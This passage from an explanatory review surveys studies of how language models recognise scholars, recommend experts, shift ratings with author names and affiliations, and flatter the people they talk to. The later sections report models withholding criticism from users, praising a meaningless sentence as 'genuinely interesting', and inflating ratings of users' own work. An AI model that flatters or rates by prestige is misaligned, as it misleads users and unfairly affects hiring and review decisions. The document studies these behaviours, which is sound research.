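Liu and colleagues found that physicists with a Wikipedia entry were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be familiar to a model than others with similar citations and career stage. This could mean that models learn from Wikipedia, or only that its editors write about people who are already prominent elsewhere.

To separate these explanations, they used the dates at which Anthropic stopped collecting training text, October 2023 for Claude 3 and April 2024 for Claude 3.5. Between those dates, 53 of the physicists gained a Wikipedia page. Liu and colleagues compared them with similar physicists, weighting each member of the comparison group by

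p / (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that someone with that record would gain a page. A physicist with a chance of 0.5 has a weight of 1, while one with a chance of 0.1 counts for only a ninth as much. This makes the comparison group resemble the 53. Claude's recognition rate was 27 percentage points higher for those with new pages, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 37.

This is the best evidence that coverage itself makes a difference, but 27 points probably overstates the effect of the page alone. Editors often create a page because someone has won a major prize or died, and the same event produces news stories and tributes that also enter the training text. Weighting by citations and career stage can't remove the effect of this extra text.

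Li and Shi report that the presence of a Wikipedia page does not explain their scores. The two results are compatible, because a page can make a person much easier to recognize even though models learn about many people in other ways, such as through widely used software.

### Whom models name as experts

A model could in principle do better than existing rankings. Lisette Espín-Noboa, who has worked on several audits of expert lists, told Computer Weekly that she turned to language models partly because they might include scientists missing from Google Scholar.

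In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested this on six openly available models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3. Three times a day for a month, they asked each for physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). Some requests were for the most influential people, and others specified a subfield, a decade or a career stage. Most models usually named real people. More than 80% of the names matched an APS author when the request was for leading physicists or for a subfield or decade, and some of the rest may be real physicists who publish elsewhere.

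The models were much worse at meeting the other conditions. Fewer than 75% of the people named had been active in the requested decade, and the best model matched the requested career stage just over half the time. When asked for a paper by each expert in a subfield, no model got the author, paper and field all right. Gemma 2 gave the same paper identifier for every expert in physics education, and that identifier did not belong to any real publication.

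The lists heavily overrepresented a few groups. Scholars based in the United States make up 30% of APS authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models named too few scholars with Asian names, the largest group among APS authors, and too many with White names. The balance of men and women was close to that of APS authors overall, but four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five. Barolo and colleagues inferred gender and ethnicity from names, so those figures are approximate.

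Some of the lean towards prominent people comes from the requests themselves. Barolo and colleagues compared the models' lists with all APS authors, most of whom are not influential, so even a correct list of the five most influential physicists would contain unusually productive and highly cited people. Requests for early-career researchers are a better test, because a senior scholar is a wrong answer. All but one of the models were less accurate on those requests than on requests for senior scholars, and the exception had returned no usable lists of senior scholars.

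Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, used a stricter baseline and got a different result. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They compared the models' lists with a baseline of 50 scholars per area, which they picked by citation count and then screened by hand. The gender split was almost the same in both. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars than the baseline contained, and all three models named somewhat more scholars from developing countries. None of the differences in gender, race or country was statistically significant.

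With lists this short, such a test can miss a fairly large gap. If the baseline for one area contained ten women and a model's list contained five, a standard chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.16, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The baseline also reflects any inequality in citations. If the field has cited women too little, a model that copies the field's ranking will show no gap.

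The same researchers asked the models for 50 important papers per area and counted a recommendation as false if they couldn't find it or if it had fewer than 100 citations. By this measure, 20% of Claude's recommendations, 15% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GLM-4's were correct. A real and excellent paper with 60 citations would have counted as false, so the score depends on how often a paper is cited as well as whether it exists.

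Two people who have won the same prize are closer to equal in accomplishment than two people with the same citation count. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for gender disparities in notable persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won particular Nobel Prizes and acting Oscars, and who had founded particular companies. They found gender disparities in GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-4 was more accurate, but some disparities remained, notably in the questions it declined to answer. Winners of the same prize still differ in fame, and both models are now old.

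None of these researchers had specialists read and rate the work of the people listed, so they can't say how closely the lists follow merit. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) notes that people who rely on conversational search engines assume the model judges content rather than citation counts and affiliations. Testing that assumption requires showing the model the same work under different names, which researchers can't do by asking it for a list of experts.

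### Does the language of the question matter?

The language of a question seems to have little effect on whether a model recognizes someone. Li and Shi repeated 240 of their prompts in Chinese, and no group's average score moved by more than 0.04. An earlier version of their scoring had shown a large gain for Chinese names, but only because Chinese prompts got longer replies.

The country named in a prompt can affect which scholars a model recommends. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 43 models nearly 930,000 requests for scholars in six disciplines for *Whose Name Comes Up?*, a later audit in the same series as Barolo's. The requests were in English, Spanish or German, and each told the model to act as a doctoral student seeking an adviser or a director seeking to hire, in one of five countries. Prompts set in South Africa produced less accurate lists. Prompts set in Japan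 produced very accurate but uniform lists, dominated by highly productive scholars. The researchers identify location as the main influence on how varied the lists were. A student who mentions where she lives may therefore get a worse list of possible advisers than a student elsewhere who makes the same request.

### Attempts to widen the lists

Using a larger model is the simplest remedy, but it only partly helps. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, reran the physics audit with 22 models in December 2025 and January 2026. Larger models repeated fewer names within a list, but small models often gave as high a share of real names. The smaller models' lists were also closer to the actual balance of men and women in physics.

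Espín-Noboa and Méndez then tried three changes that an ordinary user or developer could make. They first raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random. The names varied more between requests, but the lists became less accurate and did not cover a wider range of people.

When models were asked for a gender-balanced list of 100 physicists, the lists became more balanced, but more of the names matched no real author. Accuracy fell most when the request was for women only and stayed high when it was for men only. This is probably because physics has fewer women with extensive coverage, so a long list soon runs out of well-covered names and the model fills the rest with guesses. Users who ask for a more balanced list therefore need to check it more carefully.

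Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search only on two Gemini 2.5 models. It left accuracy about the same or slightly better but made the lists less diverse in gender and ethnicity. They suggest this is because a search finds people who are prominent online, who tend to be senior or based in rich countries. Retrieval can fill a gap in a model's stored knowledge about Doe if the user already has her name, but if the user asks only for leading soil chemists, a search may bring up a rival who has a podcast before it brings up Doe.

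No change the researchers tried improved both accuracy and balance. They propose, but have not yet tested, building systems on structured records of scholarship instead of the open web. Such records could give a model equally complete lists of Doe's papers and her rival's, but ranking the two by citations would still measure attention.

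## Does the name on a piece of work change the verdict?

Suppose a model rates an abstract about phosphorus in farmland from 0 to 10. It gives the abstract 6.5 under Jane Doe's name and 7.2 under a famous chemist's. Only the name changed, so the 0.7 difference is the prestige effect. Rating the abstract with no name shows whether the famous name raised the score or Doe's lowered it. If the unnamed abstract also gets 6.5, the famous name raised the score and Doe's had no effect. As in other audits, researchers repeat the comparison across many texts and runs.

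An author's prestige can have a large effect on how human reviewers judge a paper. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 field experiment in which Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known young researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the young researcher's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's name.

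The experiments on models give the model a text to judge, so they don't test which people a model would name on its own. They also measure verdicts on single papers or statements, which are narrower than verdicts on a person's career.

### Papers under borrowed names

Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 330 papers from 110 economics journals and had four models rate 27 versions of each, on a six-point scale from outright rejection to acceptance without changes. Twenty versions carried the name of a leading economist or an invented person, six carried a university, and one carried no name or university. The table gives the average change in rating compared with that last version.

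| Shown on the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

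A famous man's name raised GPT-4o mini's rating by more than 0.30 points, the gap between papers in the top 25 journals and those in journals ranked 51st to 75th. Claude hardly responded to famous names but still favoured MIT, so a model can respond to one sign of status but hardly to another. The gap between leading men and leading women may reflect fame as well as gender, since some of these people are better known than others. Among the invented names, which have no fame, women did about as well as men.

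Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, cite this audit and extend it beyond economics. They took ten papers from a leading multidisciplinary journal and attributed them to 40 invented people at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby. GPT-4o-mini played an editor and a specialist reviewer, scoring each paper and deciding whether to reject it. With 50 repetitions of every combination and a set of versions without author names, the researchers collected 402,500 responses.

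As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection in 6.7% of cases on average, and showing it an author's identity lowered that rate by 1.7 percentage points. A less prestigious university reduced the quality score the model gave as an editor by about 1% and the score it gave as a reviewer by 0.6%, and raised the rejection rate by about half a percentage point. The difference in rejection rates between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. Gender and race otherwise had tiny effects. The journal had published all ten papers, so few were close to rejection, and status might matter more for borderline work.

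To see what the names and universities suggested, Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. It gave the people at prestigious universities more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with 41% and 54% nationally. The CVs show strong assumptions about gender that hardly appeared in the paper reviews, so a model's associations do not always change its verdict. But a different model wrote the CVs, so they are only indirect evidence about the reviewer.

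Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, looked for effects too small to change a whole-number rating. They gave nine models the full text of 252 computer science papers, showing each paper with affiliations to highly ranked and lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons were ties, but when the ratings differed, the paper usually rated higher with the higher-ranked university. The gap was clearest with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which favored the higher-ranked university in about 26% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in about 7%. Some reviews gave the affiliation as a reason, including one that called authors from Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

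For seven of the models, the researchers also calculated an average over all the ratings the model might have given:

average rating = Σ r × P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives to rating r. If a model puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, it prints 6 and the average is 6.4. If a better-known university shifts those probabilities to 55% and 45%, it still prints 6, but the average rises to 6.45. On accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B printed a higher rating for the higher-ranked university in only 4.3% of comparisons, but its average was higher in 68.6%. These percentages count how often one university came out ahead, not by how much, and a lead of 0.01 counts as a win.

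Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation when two openly available models reviewed 165 full conference submissions. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with invented obscure ones and 7.43 with none, and Pixtral-Large's scores were just as close. But both models scored almost everything between 7 and 8, including papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, and they detected only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had planted. Because the models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, their scores had little room to show a preference for famous authors.

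Names still affect the scores that much newer models give. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four texts, each under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". Average scores under these two names differed by at most about 0.05 on a ten-point scale. But Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 higher under Chen than under Sergey and a book excerpt 0.35 lower, so an average near zero can hide larger effects on individual texts. Neither name is famous, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of prestige, and four texts are too few to show which kinds of writing a name helps.

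In a second experiment by Popov, with 90 texts written by models, all three judges scored texts labelled with a human name slightly higher than texts labelled as a model's work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar order of preference: experts first, then people in general, then language models, then unknown authors.

### Choosing one paper out of ten

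When a model has to choose, a small preference in its scores can decide the result. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, a September 2026 audit, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 research questions. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, authors, journal or conference, and citation count, as well as the authors' h-indexes and affiliations. The researchers then kept the titles and abstracts in place and swapped the other details between papers of high and low standing. In a separate test, they gave middling papers the details of elite ones.

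The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and the elite details changed 21.7%. The researchers averaged the two rates to measure each model's susceptibility, which ranged from 17.4% for GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were the next least susceptible after GPT-5.4. Each model answered each version of a question only once, under settings that allow answers to vary, so some recommendations would probably have changed even without any alteration.

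Despite the headline figure, the evidence that the changes favoured prestige is mixed. After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher prestige score. That share rose to 68.2% when middling papers received elite details, but the models still chose those papers only slightly more often than chance (27.1% against 25.6%). GPT-5.4 and Claude chose them less often than chance.

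Tracking the same papers before and after the swap gives better evidence. The highest-standing papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details and 32.5% after the swap, although their abstracts were the same. The share for low-standing papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random variation would not consistently move recommendations away from the same group of papers, so the models were responding to status.

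Much of this response may have little to do with the authors' names. In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indexes, while the university hardly mattered. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a clear preference for certain universities, but in that comparison the university was the only sign of status that varied. A model may rely on affiliation mainly when it has no more specific sign of status.

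### What a nationality or a first name suggests

A source can also change a verdict because the model expects a certain kind of person to hold certain views. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the source was hidden, average agreement was above 90%.

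Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when it came from "a person" to 0% when it came from a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a defence of public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was identified as American.

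Germani and Spitale think the models judged the statement against the view they expected its author to hold. If so, people who disagree with their governments are at particular risk, because a model may rate their arguments lower for being unusual in their country. The ratings measured agreement with an opinion, so they can't show whether the models would also rate a Chinese chemist's work lower.

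A first name can change what a model concludes about someone's character. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographical texts and collected just over four million answers. Each comparison used the same text, once with a first name typical of white Americans and once with a name typical of another group.

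Of the 19 models, 17 were more likely to call a person with an Asian name intelligent, by 4.3 percentage points on average, but 18 were less likely to call them confident, by 3.6 points. Black names reduced the share of "self-disciplined" answers by 6 points, and names from every other minority group also reduced it. But all 19 models were more likely to call people with Arab or Black names hireable, by 7.6 and 3.1 points respectively. Törnberg suggests that companies corrected the bias that outsiders test most often and left the others in place. This fits the results, though the experiment did not examine how the companies trained their models.

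Most of these gaps are small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, 116 showed a statistically significant difference, so the evidence comes mainly from how many models lean the same way. The names also came from the southern United States and may have different associations elsewhere. But if a user asks a model to describe Doe's character as well as her work, it could call her brilliant but unassertive, or capable but undisciplined, partly because of her first name.

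### Is an author's record fair evidence?

A reader who has only an abstract can't check the measurements behind it, so it can be reasonable to consider who made them. Suppose 30% of papers by chemists with strong records are excellent, compared with 10% of papers by other chemists, and that an excellent paper is three times as likely as any other to have a promising abstract. By Bayes' rule, a paper with a promising abstract has a 56% chance of being excellent if its author has a strong record and a 25% chance if not. A reader who knew these rates should judge two such papers differently even if their abstracts were identical.

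Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their own experiment because the manuscripts were identical, so the university carried no information about their quality. But they did not tell the model that they had assigned the universities themselves. A careful reader in the same position might also have used the university as a clue, so a prestige effect does not by itself prove prejudice. A stronger objection is that the model's assumptions may be wrong. In the invented CVs, the relation between prestige and tenure was backwards, and a model that relies on mistaken rates will make unfair predictions even if its reasoning is sound.

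The record should also matter less as the reader learns more about the work. If evidence from the full paper multiplies the odds of excellence by 100 instead of 3, the chances in the example become 98% and 92%, and the gap falls from 31 points to 6. A model relies too heavily on the author's name if it gives the name as much weight with the whole paper as it would with only an abstract.

Reputation counts twice when someone adds it to a verdict that already includes it. In the example, a strong record multiplies the odds of excellence by about 3.9, from 1:9 to 3:7. Suppose a hiring committee asks a model to rate Doe's rival from a promising abstract, and the model also uses his record to put the chance of excellence at 56%. If the committee assumes the rating reflects only the abstract and then adds his record, it multiplies the odds by 3.9 again and raises the chance to 83% with no new information.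 A model can make the same error within one answer if it treats a famous employer, a high citation count and a prestigious journal as three independent reasons, when one may have contributed to the others.

An author's record can also become less informative after a selection process that favours strong records. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, studied 276 papers that finance conferences had already accepted. The authors' universities, earlier publications and editorial posts did not predict which papers appeared in a top-three journal within two years. Papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher after reading the full text were 44% more likely to appear in one, after adjusting for the authors' standing. The conferences had tended to favour well-known authors, which may explain why reputation predicted nothing further. However, only 18 of the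 papers reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reputation.

GPT-4o's judgments were useful on whether a paper was correct and clearly written. Its scores for originality and significance did not predict publication, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. People usually mean originality and significance when they call someone's work "outstanding", so removing the prestige effect would not necessarily make that verdict reliable.

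### Hiding names, adding text and giving instructions

Blinding (removing the author's name and affiliation) is the most dependable remedy because the model can't respond to information it doesn't have. Blinding doesn't necessarily make the verdict less accurate. Even without names and journals, the models in the economics audit gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals.

Removing the name from a paper's first page may not hide who wrote it. Without web access, GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues chose, because earlier versions or news stories had entered its training data. The researchers had to reword titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers. Alharbi also removed acknowledgements and reference lists, which can reveal an author, and Popov recommends scrambling filenames and other hidden details.

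The writing itself can reveal something about the author. Törnberg gave the models pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. When asked whether the tone was professional, the models answered "yes" 77 percentage points less often for the second version, a far larger gap than any caused by a name. This difference remains when a user removes the name from a cover letter.

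A user comparing several works also has to remove the names from all of them, because a missing name may count against an author. Howell and colleagues' reviewer was harsher on unnamed papers, and Popov found that work often scored better with a human name than with no label. The user can't remove the name from a question such as "Is Jane Doe a leading soil chemist?", but someone who wants an opinion of her papers can paste in hers and a rival's, all without names, and ask the model to compare them.

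Giving a model the full text of a paper does not reliably remove the effect of a name. The effect persisted in the economics audit and in *Justice in Judgment*, which both used full papers. The models Alharbi tested showed no effect, but they also gave nearly every paper the same score. In the economics audit, Gemma also rated papers from as little as 0.1% of their text, and its ratings followed journal rank more closely when it had more text. But those papers carried no names, so the test can't show whether extra text weakens the effect of a name.

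Instructions to ignore prestige had mixed results in the *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* audit. A strong instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the share of recommendations that changed after the swap from 44.2% to 31.4%, but it made almost no difference when middling papers received elite details. A milder instruction not to consider fame, institutions or citations raised that share by an average of 3.9 points across GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude. The increase was statistically significant only for the three models together.

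The strong instruction cut the share of the models' explanations that mentioned signs of authority from 31.6% to 7.6%, a much steeper drop than in their recommendations. An explanation that discusses only a paper's content is therefore poor evidence that the author's status played no part.

Users can test for the effect. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, advises asking the same question with and without the source, or checking the answer with a second model. Each version needs several runs, each in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier verdict. Popov suggests averaging several runs of several models, which cancels out errors that differ between models. Averaging won't cancel out a preference the models share, such as the one for MIT that all four models in the economics audit had.

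## Do models rate the person they are talking to more highly?

A user who asks "What do you think of my paper?" reveals whose paper it is, even if every name has been removed from it. The word "my" adds no evidence for the paper's claims, but it can still raise the rating. Inflation toward the user is the average rating a model gives to records that users present as their own, minus the average rating it gives to the same records presented as a stranger's.

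High praise for Doe's record doesn't prove that the model inflates its score because she is the user, since it may praise everyone's record. In an invented example with scores out of 10, an independent panel of soil chemists gives Doe's record 6.5. A model gives it 7.6 when a user presents it as a stranger's and 8.4 when Doe presents it as her own. The model's general leniency is 7.6 − 6.5 = 1.1, and its inflation toward the user is 8.4 − 7.6 = 0.8. General leniency accounts for more than half of the 1.9 points by which the score Doe sees exceeds the panel's.

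Leniency that raises every rating by the same amount makes a word like "outstanding" mean less but leaves the order of the ratings unchanged, whereas inflation can change the order. If Doe asks how she compares with a rival whose record is equally good, the model rates her 8.4 and the rival 7.6. Inflation is also easier to measure, because researchers need only the model's own ratings from separate conversations, while measuring leniency requires a standard they trust more than the model.

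People tend to present their own careers favourably, so a careful reader who knows that a CV came from its subject has a reason to trust it slightly less. Any change in the rating should therefore be downward.

### Leniency toward everyone

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, giving it only each executive's name and company. On a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), the model gave about 60% of the executives the middle rating and almost none the lowest.

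To rule out the possibility that few executives deserved the lowest rating, Rilke and Sliwka told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth of S&P 500 executives, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. Each rating should then have gone to 20% of them, for an average of 3. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%, and its average was about 3.6. The excess of 0.6 is leniency. Measuring it required no panel, because the executives were rated relative to one another and the average should be 3 however good they are.

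Rating people side by side raised the average in one test and lowered it in another. When the model rated executives in groups of five, its ratings spread out, mostly upward, and the average rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Still only 0.8% got a 1, when 20% should have on that scale. Rilke and Sliwka also had GPT-5-mini write short job applications at five levels of quality and then rate them in separate conversations. Rating five applications at a time lowered the average by 0.3 points on the ordinary scale and 0.5 on the scale of fifths, where each rating went to roughly the right share of applications. The ratings also moved closer to the intended quality. The researchers think comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger, so it spread out the executives' ratings, which had clustered in the middle, and lowered the applications' ratings, which had started high.

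The leniency disappeared when the model had good data. In a third test, it estimated how accurately workers had typed text from blurry images, using each worker's score on one of ten pages and the average for all workers, 42.5%. It would rate a worker who got 30% right on that page at about 36, which is sensible because one page is a noisy sample. Human supervisors with the same information gave ratings almost 10 points higher when the rating set the worker's bonus, but the model's ratings did not change. A model may therefore be fairly strict about how many papers Doe has written but lenient about whether they are outstanding. Rilke and Sliwka tested only one small model and never told it that the user was the person it was rating.

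### The same text as one's own and as a stranger's

The first evidence of inflation came from comments on texts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments had become more positive. Comments were often warmer when users said they had written or liked the text, and harsher when they said they disliked it. The researchers counted how often the comments became warmer, not how much warmer, so their results can't be converted into a figure like the 0.8 in Doe's example.

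Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) came closer to the definition in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, though they studied people's conduct instead of their work. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They sent each post to a model twice, once with a request to comment on "the narrator's actions" and once as the user's own message. When the post came from the user, all seven models left out many of the criticisms they made of the narrator. The table shows three of these models, and its last column is calculated from the rates at which their verdicts changed.

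| Model | Finds fault with a stranger | Finds fault with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 48% |

Very few verdicts changed in the other direction, so random variation can't explain the gap. But the study's design may exaggerate it. The researchers asked for a comment on the stranger's actions but sent the user's post without any request, and a model might leave out a criticism because nobody had asked for a verdict. They also took the majority of five answers about the stranger but only one answer to the user. Someone who asks "Is my paper any good?" is requesting a verdict, so the gap for Doe could be smaller.

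The same researchers tested 400 posts that stated unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion when it was a stranger's rarely endorsed it outright when it was the user's. More often they found some merit in it or took no position. Models could likewise inflate their assessments of users mostly by leaving out weaknesses. A reply to Doe could describe her strengths accurately but not mention that she has published nothing for five years.

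### Mood, memory and the consumer app

Li and colleagues also added a note about the user's recent mood to the system prompt. Averaged across the models, the share of criticisms withheld rose by 13 percentage points when the note mentioned loneliness, 10 when it mentioned distress and 8 when it mentioned joy, so much of the effect may come from mentioning any emotion at all. Claude changed little in response to these notes, but its share rose by 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed. If models treat careers the way they treat conflicts, a chemist who mentions how much a rejection hurt may get a less candid opinion of the rejected paper.

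A model's memory of a user can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models either a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them. The researchers measured how often the models found no fault with the user when answering posts about personal conflicts. With a profile, that rate rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from the length of the conversation.

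Most research on sycophancy probably misses some of what ordinary users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that 96% of the 113 studies in a recent review mainly reached the models through programming interfaces. Klem and Peters sent the same Reddit conflicts to four chatbots through those interfaces and through the companies' consumer websites. They counted four behaviours: validating the user's feelings, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and taking whichever side the user took.

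| Chatbot | Sycophantic replies, programming interface | Sycophantic replies, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64% | 82% |
| Claude | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 61% |

All four models softened criticism more often on the consumer website, and Claude did so in a share of replies that was 31 percentage points higher. Klem and Peters suspect the cause is the companies' hidden instructions to be warm, but they couldn't see those instructions. Some of these behaviours can also be ordinary tact, so the percentages are not error rates.

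### Praise for weak work

Whether praise is excessive depends on the work and on the person who did it. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but not an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, built this into a measure. They scored the quality of a user's contribution, V, and the quality one would expect from such a person, E, both from 0 to 1. The amount of praise that the contribution deserves is

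W = α / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁(V − E)))

where α is the most praise that any contribution can deserve, and β₀ and β₁ set how quickly W rises as the work exceeds expectations. The researchers fitted these numbers to their own judgments of which replies went too far. Excess praise is the amount the model gives minus W, or zero if the model gives less than W. For a child with E near 0, a correct sum (V = 1) deserves a lot of praise. For an engineer with E near 1, the difference V − E is almost zero and W is much smaller.

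By this measure, 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15% from GPT-5.4 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by subject. Claude praised too much in 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions, which have right answers, and in 42% of replies about moral reasoning. A question about whether Doe's work is original is more like the moral questions. The measure doesn't compare how a model rates the user with how it rates a stranger, so it can't distinguish favoring the user from being lenient with everyone.

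In one of these tests, the user was a therapist who gave a shallow argument about why being a physician is moral. Claude called it an answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally". In another, a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance". The researchers had chosen the sentence because it means nothing, but Claude described the tension in it as "genuinely interesting".

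The therapist and the teacher were invented, but real users have formed similar beliefs about themselves. Jain and colleagues cite a man who spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. They describe this as an extreme case in which sycophancy may have played a part. This one case doesn't show how often such beliefs develop, or how much of his belief came from the model.

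### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies commonly train a preference model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would choose, then further train the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that flatter them, the chatbot learns to flatter.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether people do choose such replies, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

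P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σαᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight that people gave to that feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so between two otherwise equal replies, the one that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56 times in 100. That is a slight preference, but training applies it over and over.

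People also preferred truthful replies. When the researchers selected replies that Claude 2's preference model scored highly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic in every way.

Training on human feedback could plausibly produce inflated praise as well as leniency. People have much more reason to reward praise for their own poem than for a stranger's, so a model that learns from both could learn to treat them differently. This is an inference, since Sharma and colleagues analysed agreement with users' beliefs, not praise for users' work. Such training also wouldn't explain why Grok has praised its owner, Elon Musk, to other people.

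Users reward flattery in experiments too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people read or discuss advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated the sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A company guided by its users' ratings would therefore steer its models toward flattery.

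In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote. The company withdrew the update within days, which *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes to public concern. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users, which fits the explanation above. But users were complaining about how the model treated them, so their complaints can't show whether it had also become more generous to other people.

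Reducing one kind of sycophancy may leave another in place. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that several openly available models had distinct patterns of internal activity for praising the user and for agreeing with the user's false claims. When they strengthened the pattern for praise, the models praised users much more but agreed with their false claims barely more often. A company could therefore train a model to correct Doe's arithmetic without making it more candid about her career. A written rule against flattery could have the same gap if it covered only agreement.

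Doe can try to avoid the inflation by presenting her CV as a stranger's, in a new conversation with memory switched off. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested several remedies, including a similar one that rewrote users' questions about conflicts in the third person, and had mixed results. Even if Doe's approach works, it removes only the inflation. In the invented example, she would still get 7.6, which is 1.1 points above the panel's score. She should also avoid saying that she dislikes the CV, since the assistants in the 2023 tests became harsher when users said they disliked a text.

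### The person who isn't in the conversation

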